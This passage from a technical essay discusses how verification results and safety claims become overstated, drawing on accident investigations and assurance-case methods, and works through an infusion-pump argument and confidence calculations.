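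In 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the Ministry had misrepresented how far VIPER's design had been proved. In June of that year, the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the Ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and its dealings with Charter, and the minister replied that he had nothing to add (Hansard, 1991). Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court decided what a seller must have done before calling a design proved, and nobody ever completed the formal verification.

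It is hard to say who misled whom, since Charter had printed the claim itself. The lawsuit did not depend on a fault in the chip, so the case shows that an overstatement can cause a costly dispute even if the product works.

### How results lose their scope

The Libcrux and VIPER cases show overstated claims. Approvals that went wrong help show how such claims get past the people who are supposed to question them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied the official reports on four cases: the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, two battery failures on Boeing 787 aircraft, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. They looked for activities that gave people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they revealed about real problems, which they call *probative blindness*.

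One cause of overstatement is that people leave out a result's limits as they report it up an organisation. Cohn noticed this with proofs. A brochure can omit an assumption such as "nobody resets the machine during an instruction", but the formal statement of the theorem has to include it because it is one of the theorem's conditions.

Verification claims can become overstated without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer runs a model checker on the infusion pump's controller and reports that no memory errors occur while the controller handles messages of up to 64 bytes. Her manager shortens this to "memory safety formally verified". Someone preparing slides for the approval meeting writes "formally verified software", and a committee member concludes that the pump will not give an overdose. Each could reasonably have assumed that the details were in an earlier document.

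On the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam hit the wing at launch, and engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage. The model had been validated only for much smaller impacts. The engineers were unsure of their conclusion and asked for better images, but nobody passed on the request. Their uncertainty was mostly lost as the result was reported up to the mission managers, who heard mainly that the strike was not a safety problem. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

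The limits can also be lost when one organisation builds on another's work. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries for the Boeing 787, drove a nail through one battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. The test used a development version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature. Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's.

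Boeing's final assessment put the chance that a cell would vent smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. Investigators later found that the assessment assumed a failure would not spread, but did not identify this as an assumption. To a reviewer at the end of the chain, three companies appeared to have reached the same conclusion, but only one had tested it.

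### When one check replaces another

An overstated result does more damage when it leads people to drop other precautions. GS Yuasa's conclusion from the nail test influenced the design of the box around the battery, so the error affected the battery's protection as well as the documentation.

A team was aboard the Deepwater Horizon, ready to run an extra test of the cement meant to seal the well. The managers followed a decision tree drawn up in advance and chose to rely on pressure tests alone, so they flew the team back to shore. The cement did not hold, and the blowout in April 2010 killed 11 people.

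These were physical tests, but software developers make the same kind of trade, as the pump's makers would if they dropped its memory protection because of their proof. Saving effort is one of the main attractions of formal verification. Bhargavan writes that it lets testers and reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts of a program, and he is right that this is a great advantage. But this helps only if they know which parts are unverified. A reviewer who trusted the "yes" entries in libcrux's status table would have skipped modules whose proofs nobody was running, and those modules would have received less attention than code that nobody had claimed was verified.

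A false "verified" label can be worse than no verification, because without the label somebody would probably have tested the code more thoroughly.

### Why reviewers look for confirmation

People tend to examine evidence less critically if it supports the conclusion they prefer. Psychologists have shown this in experiments, and Rae and Alexander found behaviour that fits the pattern in the accident reports they studied.

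The pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon are a good example. The crew expected a routine confirmation that the well was sealed. They reduced the pressure in the drill pipe, but it rose again, and they should have concluded that the well was leaking. Instead, they attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before, and changed the test to use a different pipe. The pressure in that pipe stayed low, so they accepted the result they had expected, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

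NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof by wanting engineers to show that the foam strike was dangerous, rather than that it was safe. Before an earlier flight, a report had given a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same part of the fuel tank. The calculation left out several known foam losses and counted missing records as evidence that nothing had fallen off. The accident investigators later estimated the chance of foam loss at about 10%, rather than 1%.

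Automated checks are open to the same bias, because everybody usually hopes for a pass. GS Yuasa examined every battery with a CT scanner and rejected fewer than 1% of them. After the fires, investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show the defects it was supposed to detect, so the low rejection rate was not good evidence that the batteries were well made. Nearly all of the faulty verification harnesses that Kolyakov and colleagues found had also passed, so nobody had a reason to look at them.

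Failed checks get much more attention than passed ones. When a static analyser gives a warning, developers often argue that it is a false alarm, and they are often right, but they seldom look as hard for a false pass. A reviewer could correct for this by spending at least as much time asking how a check could have passed wrongly as the developers spent explaining away its warnings.

Earlier approvals make the bias stronger, because anyone who questions a claim that several reviews have accepted is also questioning the colleagues who signed it off. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had accepted foam strikes in a series of reviews, and many of the managers who would have had to reopen the question had taken part in the most recent one.

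### When the document is enough: Nimrod

Regulators often require a particular analysis or document, and people can come to treat the requirement as met once the document exists. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. That safety case was a paper exercise and did not rely on automated checks, so it is evidence about how people approve safety cases, not about proofs or test suites.

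On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss for the British government. BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

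Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

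The Nimrod safety case had most of the features that usually reassure an outsider, including a long document, years of work by a major manufacturer and an independent adviser. None of them helped, because nobody seriously expected to find a problem. Rae and Alexander add that such cases often cover equipment already in service, so a serious finding would be expensive and embarrassing. People may then work diligently, but mainly to support what they already believe.

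They found the same shift from safety to compliance in the US investigators' report on one of the Boeing 787 fires, where the word "compliance" appears 58 times and "risk" 18 times. Word counts are weak evidence by themselves, but most of the references to compliance concern activities that met the rules and still missed the danger. The FAA had also approved Boeing's certification plan in advance, so anyone who later questioned the analysis had to question a process that everyone had already agreed to.

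Automated checks could make this problem worse because they produce documents with so little effort. A test suite can generate a new report every night, and a manager can confirm that the report exists without asking what it covers. Libcrux's status table provided the expected statement of what was verified, but the statement was wrong.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one (UK MAA, 2014). Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion, though they agreed that wording affects what people look for. Haddon-Cave also wanted to discourage PowerPoint because slides lead an audience to watch rather than think, a reason he repeated in a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Columbia's investigators had made a similar complaint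 about NASA's slides.

### How strong the evidence is

All of this evidence comes from case studies, most of them of disasters. Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which mistaken beliefs about safety were already known to have played a part. They did not look at projects where the same habits caused no harm, so their work can't show how much those habits raise the risk. They acknowledge this and present their explanations as cautious hypotheses. They also relied on official reports written after the accidents, and knowing the outcome can make an assumption look more reckless than it did at the time.

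The libcrux and VIPER cases avoid some of the problems of hindsight, because anyone can compare the claims with the proofs without waiting for an accident. But they show only that the descriptions were too broad, not that a particular buyer or regulator would have decided differently after reading accurate ones. The decryption failures in Signal, the clearest harm in the libcrux case, came from unverified code. Better documentation might have led someone to test that code on more kinds of processor.

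A controlled experiment could settle this. Researchers could give two groups of experienced assessors the same evidence for the same pump, one with an accurate summary and the other with an inflated one, and compare approval rates. They could also plant a serious flaw and see whether the inflated summary made assessors less likely to find it. Rae and Alexander wrote in 2017 that nobody had directly studied whether people judge unwelcome safety information more harshly than welcome information. The experiments they cite on this bias concern other kinds of judgement.

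Rae and Alexander cite a European exercise from the early 1990s in which several teams assessed the risks of a chemical plant, and the results varied greatly from team to team. If safety analysts differ that much, reviewers may well differ too, but the exercise did not test reviewers.

The explanations are still worth taking seriously because they fit what psychologists know about bias, and similar failures have occurred in organisations as different as NASA and an Australian government department. Guarding against such failures also takes little effort. An assessor who asks to see the original result instead of the summary loses very little if the summary turns out to be accurate.

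### Safety cases written by machines

Language models can now fluently draft much of a safety case, and Bloomfield (2025) worries about how this will affect review. His conference talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, based on his work with Rushby, describes AI as articulate, persuasive and beguiling, and lists reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks of using it.

He also asked why he had once preferred the "worse" of two safety reports. The rest of the talk suggests that engineers learn about their system by struggling to write its safety case. A clumsy report whose authors have worked through every hazard may therefore be a better basis for a decision than a polished one whose authors have not. If a model writes the report, the engineers may not gain that understanding.

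Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro, a current model at the time, translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English. In 36 of them, about 13%, the meaning changed or part of it disappeared. One claim about "internal and external" abnormal conditions came back without those words, and another lost a clause about what was necessary for safe operation. People drop the same kinds of qualifications when they summarise a proof. Comparing the two English versions caught many of the losses, but it could miss a mistake that the model made when translating into logic and then repeated when translating back.

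Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to notice, because a reader who has found no errors in fifty pages is unlikely to read the next fifty as carefully.

He also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in an engineering project's report. Both raised sensible doubts, such as errors in the tools, missing requirements and assumptions about the hardware. Neither found the specific doubt he considered most important, though they did find the general class it belonged to. He thought the models could be useful for discussion and that using two gave a helpful second opinion. But he warned that they may share blind spots from their training data, and that long lists of plausible doubts can distract people from the few that matter.

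When a language model writes the safety case, the reviewer also loses a clue, because confused writing has often been a sign that the authors did not understand their own system. The model can describe the pump's 64-byte proof clearly and confidently even if nobody at the company knows what happens when a 65-byte message arrives. The reviewer can still find out by asking the engineers in person.

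## How can a safety argument state what a check does not cover?

Suppose the infusion pump's makers write in their safety case that "the software is formally verified and safe". This omits the property they verified and the version of the software, and no model checker can establish that a pump is safe. Safety engineers have developed several ways to write such a claim more precisely, which differ mainly in where the limits go. Some put them in the claim itself or in the step that leads to it, and others in a separate argument or a list of doubts.

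### What a claim should contain

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for assurance cases. Its first edition, which IEEE (2011) adopted unchanged, required each claim to be a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. The claim also had to give limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits, and on the conditions under which the claim applies. If the claim held for only some versions of a product, it had to identify them.

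"The controller has no memory errors" would have failed this test because it gives no conditions. Adding "while it handles messages of up to 64 bytes" supplies one. The first edition also required the support for a claim to cover every condition in which the claim applies, so the makers could not leave the condition out to make the claim sound stronger.

The uncertainty was allowed to be zero "where accurate". Zero would rarely be accurate, even when a developer has a proof, because the tool that checked the proof may have a bug.

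The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), leaves the definition of a claim to another part of the series and gives examples instead. In one, a memory board fails less than once in 1,000 years of operation. In another, a certificate is valid until a given date. In a third, tests covered 99% of the code and the supplier reviewed the remaining 1%, so the claim includes both the gap in testing and what was done about it. The last example, that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed, is much weaker because it gives no limits and is a claim about the panel's opinion.

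The current edition has firmer rules for evidence. Each item has four parts:

- the artefact itself, such as a test report;
- the scope within which it applies;
- its uncertainty, including the credibility of its source and the accuracy of any measurement;
- its assumptions.

A developer who filled in all four parts for the pump's proof would already have written down most of its limits. But the standard sets no requirements for the quality of their content, so a case can conform and still state the wrong scope.

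The first edition made it optional to say how long a claim applies. That is reasonable for a proof about a fixed program, but not for evaluations of AI models. On the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, one model failed every attempt, but its successors succeeded within months. A claim about what attackers' models cannot do should therefore have an end date.

### From a measurement to a safety claim

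A precise claim can still go beyond its evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, concentrates on the reasoning from evidence to claim. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) gives an example that starts with the results of tests based on a program's requirements.

The first step leads to a measured claim that the tests achieved a specified level of coverage, such as modified condition/decision coverage. Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat this step as certain, because the measured claim should state only what the evidence is.

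The second step leads to the useful claim that the software contains no unreachable code, which is code that should never run in service, such as leftover debugging routines. Such code is dangerous because a fault may cause it to run anyway, with unpredictable results. The second step needs a theory of why good coverage rules out unreachable code. The step holds only under certain conditions, which go into a sideclaim. The sideclaim might be that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program and not on the source code, since a compiler may add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source.

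Overstatement usually enters at the second step, when someone infers the useful claim from the measured one. A reviewer can check the measured claim against the test report, but no report contains the useful claim. The inference changes the subject from a set of test runs to the software as a whole, or from a model of the pump to the pump on a ward. In ordinary prose, a writer can make that change with the word "so". Readers of a summary may then see only the useful claim, as happened with the "yes" entries in libcrux's status table.

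Bloomfield and Rushby write that the conditions in sideclaims are often the main source of remaining doubt in a case. A reviewer with only an hour for the pump's case should probably spend most of it on those conditions.

In their earlier manifesto for the method, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest examining the second step by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In their example, developers argue that a test oracle is sound because they validated it extensively on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, an oracle that misjudges the new ones could have done just as well on the old version, so the validation is no evidence that the oracle judges the new requirements correctly.

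The same question applies to the pump. If the compiler had introduced a memory error, the model checker would still have passed the source code. The proof is therefore no evidence about the compiler, so the makers need a sideclaim about the compiler.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every finished step in the argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the claims below it are. Developers who can't yet meet this standard may add a placeholder sideclaim meaning "something missing here". No evidence supports the placeholder, so it remains visible as a gap until somebody resolves it.

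This rule is useful, but developers can satisfy it too easily. The sideclaim "the test environment represents real use in all relevant respects" would make almost any step deductive and hide every doubt the method is supposed to expose. A sideclaim should be narrow enough for one engineer to investigate.

### A separate argument about confidence

Sideclaims make an argument longer and harder to follow. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed splitting the argument into a safety argument, which gives the reasons the system is safe, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) describes how this works.

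Small squares on the diagram, called *assurance claim points*, connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Developers can attach one to a link between claims, to a piece of evidence, or to background information such as the list of hazards. In the confidence argument at each point, they have to show that there is good reason to accept that part of the case, that they have identified the remaining uncertainties, and that those uncertainties are acceptable.

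The pump's makers could attach such a point to the model checker's report. In the confidence argument, they would explain why they trust the tool on this kind of code and name the compiler and the processor as remaining uncertainties. They might then argue that these uncertainties are acceptable because they also tested the compiled program on the real processor.

Hawkins and colleagues split the argument because mixing the two kinds of reasoning tends to produce a larger, "often rambling" argument. They accept that developers of very large cases may have to write confidence arguments only for the riskiest points.

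Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument has a serious drawback for automated evidence, because someone who reads only the safety argument sees the claims without the doubts about them. Managers missed the uncertainty about the shuttle Columbia's foam strike in this way. A sensible compromise would be to keep any condition that affects how people use the product in the claim, and to move only the reasons for trusting the tool into the confidence argument. The 64-byte limit belongs in the claim because a hospital could violate it by connecting a new device.

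### Counting the reasons for doubt

Goodenough and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, start from the doubts. They take from Francis Bacon the principle that confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. They write a typical step in an argument as

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots stand for unlisted exceptions, because the list is never complete. This approach later became a notation called *eliminative argumentation*.

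Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In one test, the controller commanded an overdose |
| Undermining | The evidence or another premise | The model checker's report is for an older version of the controller |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The report is correct, but the compiler introduced an error |

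Each kind calls for a different response. The makers would have to repair the controller in the first example, run the check again in the second, and either get evidence about the compiler or narrow their claim in the third.

The makers then express their confidence as a count. If they have identified six defeaters and removed five, they report "5 out of 6". This count shows how much of the known work is done, and it does not mean that the claim is 83% likely to be true.

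The score depends heavily on how people divide up their doubts. If the one remaining defeater is "the 12 warnings may be real defects", the score is 5 out of 6. If each warning is its own defeater, the score for the same pump is 5 out of 17. A team can also improve its score by adding trivial doubts that it can quickly remove, and a team that thought of only one doubt and removed it has a perfect score. The list of defeaters is therefore much more informative than the score.

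*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a disagreement about what removing a defeater achieves. Some people think it only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt, while others think the argument deserves extra credit for surviving a challenge. The first view is right about the logic, since the conclusion follows from the premises as it did before. But an assessor who knows that capable people searched hard for flaws has good reason to be more confident than one who knows that nobody looked. The credit should depend on the quality of the search, which a count of defeaters does not measure.

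### Doubts that developers accept

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that some defeaters must remain as residual doubts, but they insist that developers decide this consciously and record it in the case. For static analyser warnings, they consider the number of warnings and how likely and severe the underlying faults could be. Twelve warnings is not many, but one in the code that sets the pump's rate would matter more than a hundred in the code that dims its screen.

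Developers must also decide which doubts, or defeaters, to work on first. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. They suggest ranking each defeater by its possible effect on confidence in the main claim, its effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that it is justified, and the effort needed to settle it. They also recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

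The most detailed proposal for recording doubts is from June 2026. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and turned them into a form to fill in for each defeater:

| Part of the card | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date and status, such as open, mitigated or residual |
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, a description of the doubt, and how it came to light |
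| Why? | The rationale, the underlying assumptions, and the severity or potential impact |
| Who? | The people and automated tools involved, with the people's expertise |
| When? | The triggering event, the frequency, and the phase of the system's life |
| Where? | The component and the operating conditions |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, how reliable the mitigation is, its limitations, and the remaining risks |
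| Comments | Anything else |

One of their cards is about a small drone that combines a camera, radar and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This does nothing about radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. A reader can quickly see this gap because the causes and the remedy are on the same page. The card acknowledges that the drone may still miss an aircraft.

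The evidence for Defeater Cards is thin so far. Gohar and colleagues completed the cards themselves, one for the drone and one for a program made of DNA strands, and published twelve more from seven safety-critical systems. These examples show that the form suits very different technologies, but not that reviewers who use the cards find more flaws than reviewers who don't. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

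Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Defeaters were among the most common ways of assessing confidence, along with peer review and checklists. The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the study cannot establish how common the use of defeaters is across industry.

### The pump argument rewritten

The pump's makers can now replace "the software is formally verified and safe". The first thing they notice is that even "no memory errors" was too broad. Their model checker looked for out-of-bounds access, where the program reads or writes outside a block of memory reserved for it, but not for memory leaks. The new argument looks like this:

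| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measured claim | The model checker found no out-of-bounds access in the source code of controller version 3.1, in any modelled execution that handles a message of up to 64 bytes. |
| Useful claim | When the pump is in use, out-of-bounds access does not change the rate that the controller commands. |
| Sideclaim on message length | No message longer than 64 bytes can reach the controller. |
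| Sideclaim on the compiler | The compiler does not introduce out-of-bounds access. |
| Sideclaim on the hardware | The processor and memory behave as the tool's model assumes. |
| Sideclaim on the dose requirement | The written requirements give the right dose limits for every drug. |
| First defeater | In service mode, the controller reads messages from a second port, which has no length check. |
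| Second defeater | A stuck key can enter ten times the rate that the nurse intended. |
| Residual doubt | Any of the 12 unresolved static analysis warnings may be a real defect. |

The useful claim in the table does not need the sideclaim on the dose requirement, because a program can be free of out-of-bounds access and still use the wrong dose limits. The makers need the sideclaim one step higher, where they combine the memory result with the test results on dose calculation to conclude that the controller does not command an overdose. Without the sideclaim at that step, neither the proof nor the tests would expose a misplaced decimal point in the requirements.

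The step to the useful claim is still not deductive, because the model checker examined only the handling of messages and some other part of the software might overwrite the rate. The makers need a fifth sideclaim, that no other code can write to the memory that holds the rate. Their best evidence for it is the pump's memory protection, which stops the pump if code writes outside its assigned area.

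The first defeater undercuts the argument because a long message through the second port would make the proof irrelevant. The makers remove this defeater by disabling the port whenever the pump is delivering a drug, and they record a test that confirms the port is disabled.

The second defeater is harder to remove. A fixed dose limit would catch only some of the errors, because ten times a very low rate may still be below the drug's limit. Until the makers add a better safeguard, such as stuck-key detection, this defeater stays open, and the case cannot support the claim that the controller does not command an overdose.

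The 12 warnings are also an open defeater until someone investigates them. Suppose an engineer finds that all 12 are in the code that prints the event log. A defect there could spoil a printout, but the memory protection would keep it from changing the rate. The makers can then accept the warnings as a residual doubt, giving that reason. They can no longer cite their proof as grounds for removing the memory protection, because both the fifth sideclaim and the decision about the warnings now depend on that protection.

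The remaining claim is that, under four stated conditions, one kind of programming error does not change the pump's rate. It sounds much less impressive than the original sentence, but a committee can base a decision on it.

### A short limitation statement

Most people who rely on the proof will never read the full argument. The makers should therefore attach a short statement to the result and copy it wherever the result appears:

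| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property | No out-of-bounds access |
| Scope | Source code of controller version 3.1, handling messages of up to 64 bytes |
| Assumptions | Longer messages cannot reach the controller; the compiler introduces no errors of this kind; the processor and memory behave as modelled |
| Tool and version | Model checker version 5.2, default checks, unwinding assertions on |
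| Not checked | Memory leaks, dose calculation, dose limits, the keypad, and code that does not handle messages |
| What would void the result | A change to the controller code, compiler, processor or message routes; a bug in version 5.2 of the tool that could hide an error |

Developers are most likely to leave out the last row, but it may be the most useful one after approval. An engineer who replaces the processor two years later can see at once from this row that the proof no longer applies. Without it, the engineer would have to work that out from the assumptions, and might not think to look.

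The statement of the result does not mention patients or overdoses, which belong to the useful claim. Leaving them out makes a hurried reader less likely to confuse the result with that claim.

### FlashProve's notice

Anthropic made such a statement in November 2026, when it released FlashProve, a research prototype for checking which AI model wrote a reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. It then attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply, and a customer can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

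Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a prover that creates proofs, a fast verifier written in C++ that checks them in daily use, and a slow verifier written in Lean that serves as a reference. Anthropic used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete (honest proofs pass), sound (false proofs have a negligible chance of passing) and zero-knowledge (the proofs reveal nothing about the weights).

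Anthropic warns that the system exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code. It does not promise that they match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and Anthropic provides an interactive tool to help.

Anthropic proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof, which is good evidence but not a proof. The prover has neither kind of evidence behind it, so it needs an ordinary code audit. This gap matters little for soundness, because a verifier is supposed to reject whatever a faulty or dishonest prover produces, but it matters more for secrecy, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights.

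Other limits are about what a proof covers. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several from the technical report. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments), far less than a typical conversation. It applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its words the same way. Anthropic also did not include protection against attackers who learn something about the weights from how long a proof takes to produce.

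Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that customers need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust, because a dishonest provider could supply the fingerprint of a cheaper model. They also need to know which tokens the proof covers, since a proof about part of a reply does not authenticate the rest. A check may also fail even when the provider used the right model. The researchers scored 192 replies that the model had produced with ordinary arithmetic, and none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position.

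These limits fit the pattern of the pump argument. The measured claim is that the C++ verifier accepted a proof for certain tokens. The useful claim is that the model an evaluator approved wrote the reply. The sideclaims are that the fingerprint is genuine, that the proof covers the whole reply, that the C++ verifier is as strict as the Lean one, and that the Lean statements mean what the paper says they mean.

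Anthropic's notice is better than most because it states exactly what may disagree and who has to compare them. It does not state whether anyone outside the project has done so. A safety case that relied on FlashProve would have to state who compared the versions and when.

### Length, ritual and doubts nobody thought of

Safety cases are already long, and all these methods make them longer. The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed named extra work and poor guidance among the barriers to assessing confidence. Gohar and colleagues concede that complete documentation takes considerable time and that each project has to decide for itself how to balance completeness against time.

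Stating a limit often takes only a few words, though. *Sable* (2026), another team's paper on a similar system, reports that FlashProve's protocol is proved in Lean "while its C++ and CUDA programs are tested". This preserves the most important distinction, between what was proved and what was tested. Defeater Cards and full confidence arguments are worth the effort only for the parts of a case where a mistake could do serious harm.

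A more worrying possibility is that developers will paste the same limitation statement into every case and reviewers will soon learn to skip it. People treated the Nimrod safety case as a formality, and a statement of limits could easily become one too. Gohar and colleagues found published defeaters so vague that they amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers choose or leave out doubts to make a case look more robust than it is, and they admit that their cards do not prevent this.

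A reviewer can detect an empty disclaimer by asking whether it would fit another product equally well. "No verification method can find every defect" fits every product, so it doesn't help the reviewer assess this one. A more useful statement is "Messages over 64 bytes were not checked", which applies to this controller and lets a reviewer ask an engineer what happens when such a message arrives. Stating a limit is also more useful if somebody has to act on it. ISO/IEC/IEEE notes that the limitations of an assurance case show up in operating documents, training and user aids. For the pump, the service manual could warn technicians that connecting a new device to the data port may invalidate the proof.

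No method can list the doubts that nobody has thought of. Goodenough and colleagues compare defeaters with hazards, which engineers also never find in full. This poses a problem for Bloomfield and Rushby, who consider a case finished only when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They write that a case falls short of this standard when there may be doubts that its developers do not know about. Developers can aim for this standard but can never be sure they have met it, so a safety case should not claim that they have.

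Careful wording gives some protection against gaps that nobody has considered. "Verified for messages of up to 64 bytes" excludes longer messages, and "no out-of-bounds access" excludes stuck keys. But "Verified, except for the keypad and the display" implies that the check covered everything else. Developers should therefore define the scope by what they checked and treat the list of unchecked items only as a reminder.

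A safety argument cannot state an assumption that nobody noticed, such as the belief that the dose limits in the test oracle came from an independent source. Outside reviewers may find some of these assumptions, and reports from pumps in use will reveal others. The makers will then need to know which results relied on the assumption, and they can find out quickly only if each result has its version and conditions attached.

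## Should confidence be given as a number?

A regulator may understand every claim and condition in the infusion pump's safety case and still not know how confident to be that the controller does not command an overdose. The makers could describe their confidence in words, such as "high", or give it as a probability. A confidence of 0.9 would mean that an assessor thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true.

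Confidence describes an assessor's belief in a claim, which may itself contain a probability. The probability of failure on demand, by contrast, is a property of the pump. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecast is that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the confidence is 95%.

### For and against numbers

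Words for confidence are often ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to its failure. Numbers also help engineers compare two versions of an argument, find the weakest claims and decide where a less critical product needs less evidence.

A confidence figure can also put a risk figure in perspective. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

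R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The overall risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the confidence that the safety case is right, R₁ is the risk if it is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the pump's safety case puts the chance of an overdose at one in a million per demand, but the chance could be one in 1,000 if the case is wrong. With 90% confidence in the case, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the case. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the case is wrong, so lowering R₁ would hardly change it.

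The main danger is false precision. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously concerned about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this case, although they favour using numbers. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement to a single figure.

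### How much a piece of evidence adds

The calculation starts with the evidence. Let E be the measured claim that the model checker passed the pump's code, and C the useful claim that the code has no memory errors. The *posterior* P(C|E) is the probability that C is true given E. Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 0.70 in C before seeing the result. She expects the tool to pass correct code every time, and to pass faulty code one time in 20 because the tool or its model of the processor may be wrong. Then

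P(C|E) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

A high posterior can follow from weak evidence. A second assessor might start with a confidence of 0.98 and see only a test run that faulty code would pass nine times out of ten. His posterior also rounds to 0.98, but the tests contributed almost nothing to it.

*Good's measure*, named after the statistician I. J. Good, reveals the difference:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

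The log-likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the claim is true, a model checker and a test run might both be certain to pass. If it is false, the model checker might still pass with probability 0.05 and the test run with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 10, the measure is then log(1/0.05), or 1.3, for the model checker and log(1/0.9), or about 0.05, for the test run. A value of zero means the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Bloomfield and Rushby use measures like this to decide whether evidence is worth relying on. They then use the posterior, which is the probability of the claim given the evidence, as the confidence figure and multiply it by the confidence in any sideclaim.

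The hardest input to estimate is P(E|not C), the chance that a faulty program would pass. Mutation testing can supply some data, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and the testing does not cover faults in the requirement itself. Experts have to estimate the rest. Barrett and colleagues note that the method does not specify how large Good's measure, or any similar one, should be.

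### The pump's four claims

Suppose the makers have added stuck-key detection and dealt with the other open defeaters. The claim that the controller does not command an overdose now depends on four smaller claims, to which the assessors give these assumed confidences:

| Claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| There are no memory errors | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The dose logic is correct | 0.95 | 0.05 |
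| The dose requirement is right | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The environment model is right | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The *product rule* multiplies the confidences:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.754

This is the probability that all four claims are true, provided that they are independent. The *sum of doubts* rule adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.73

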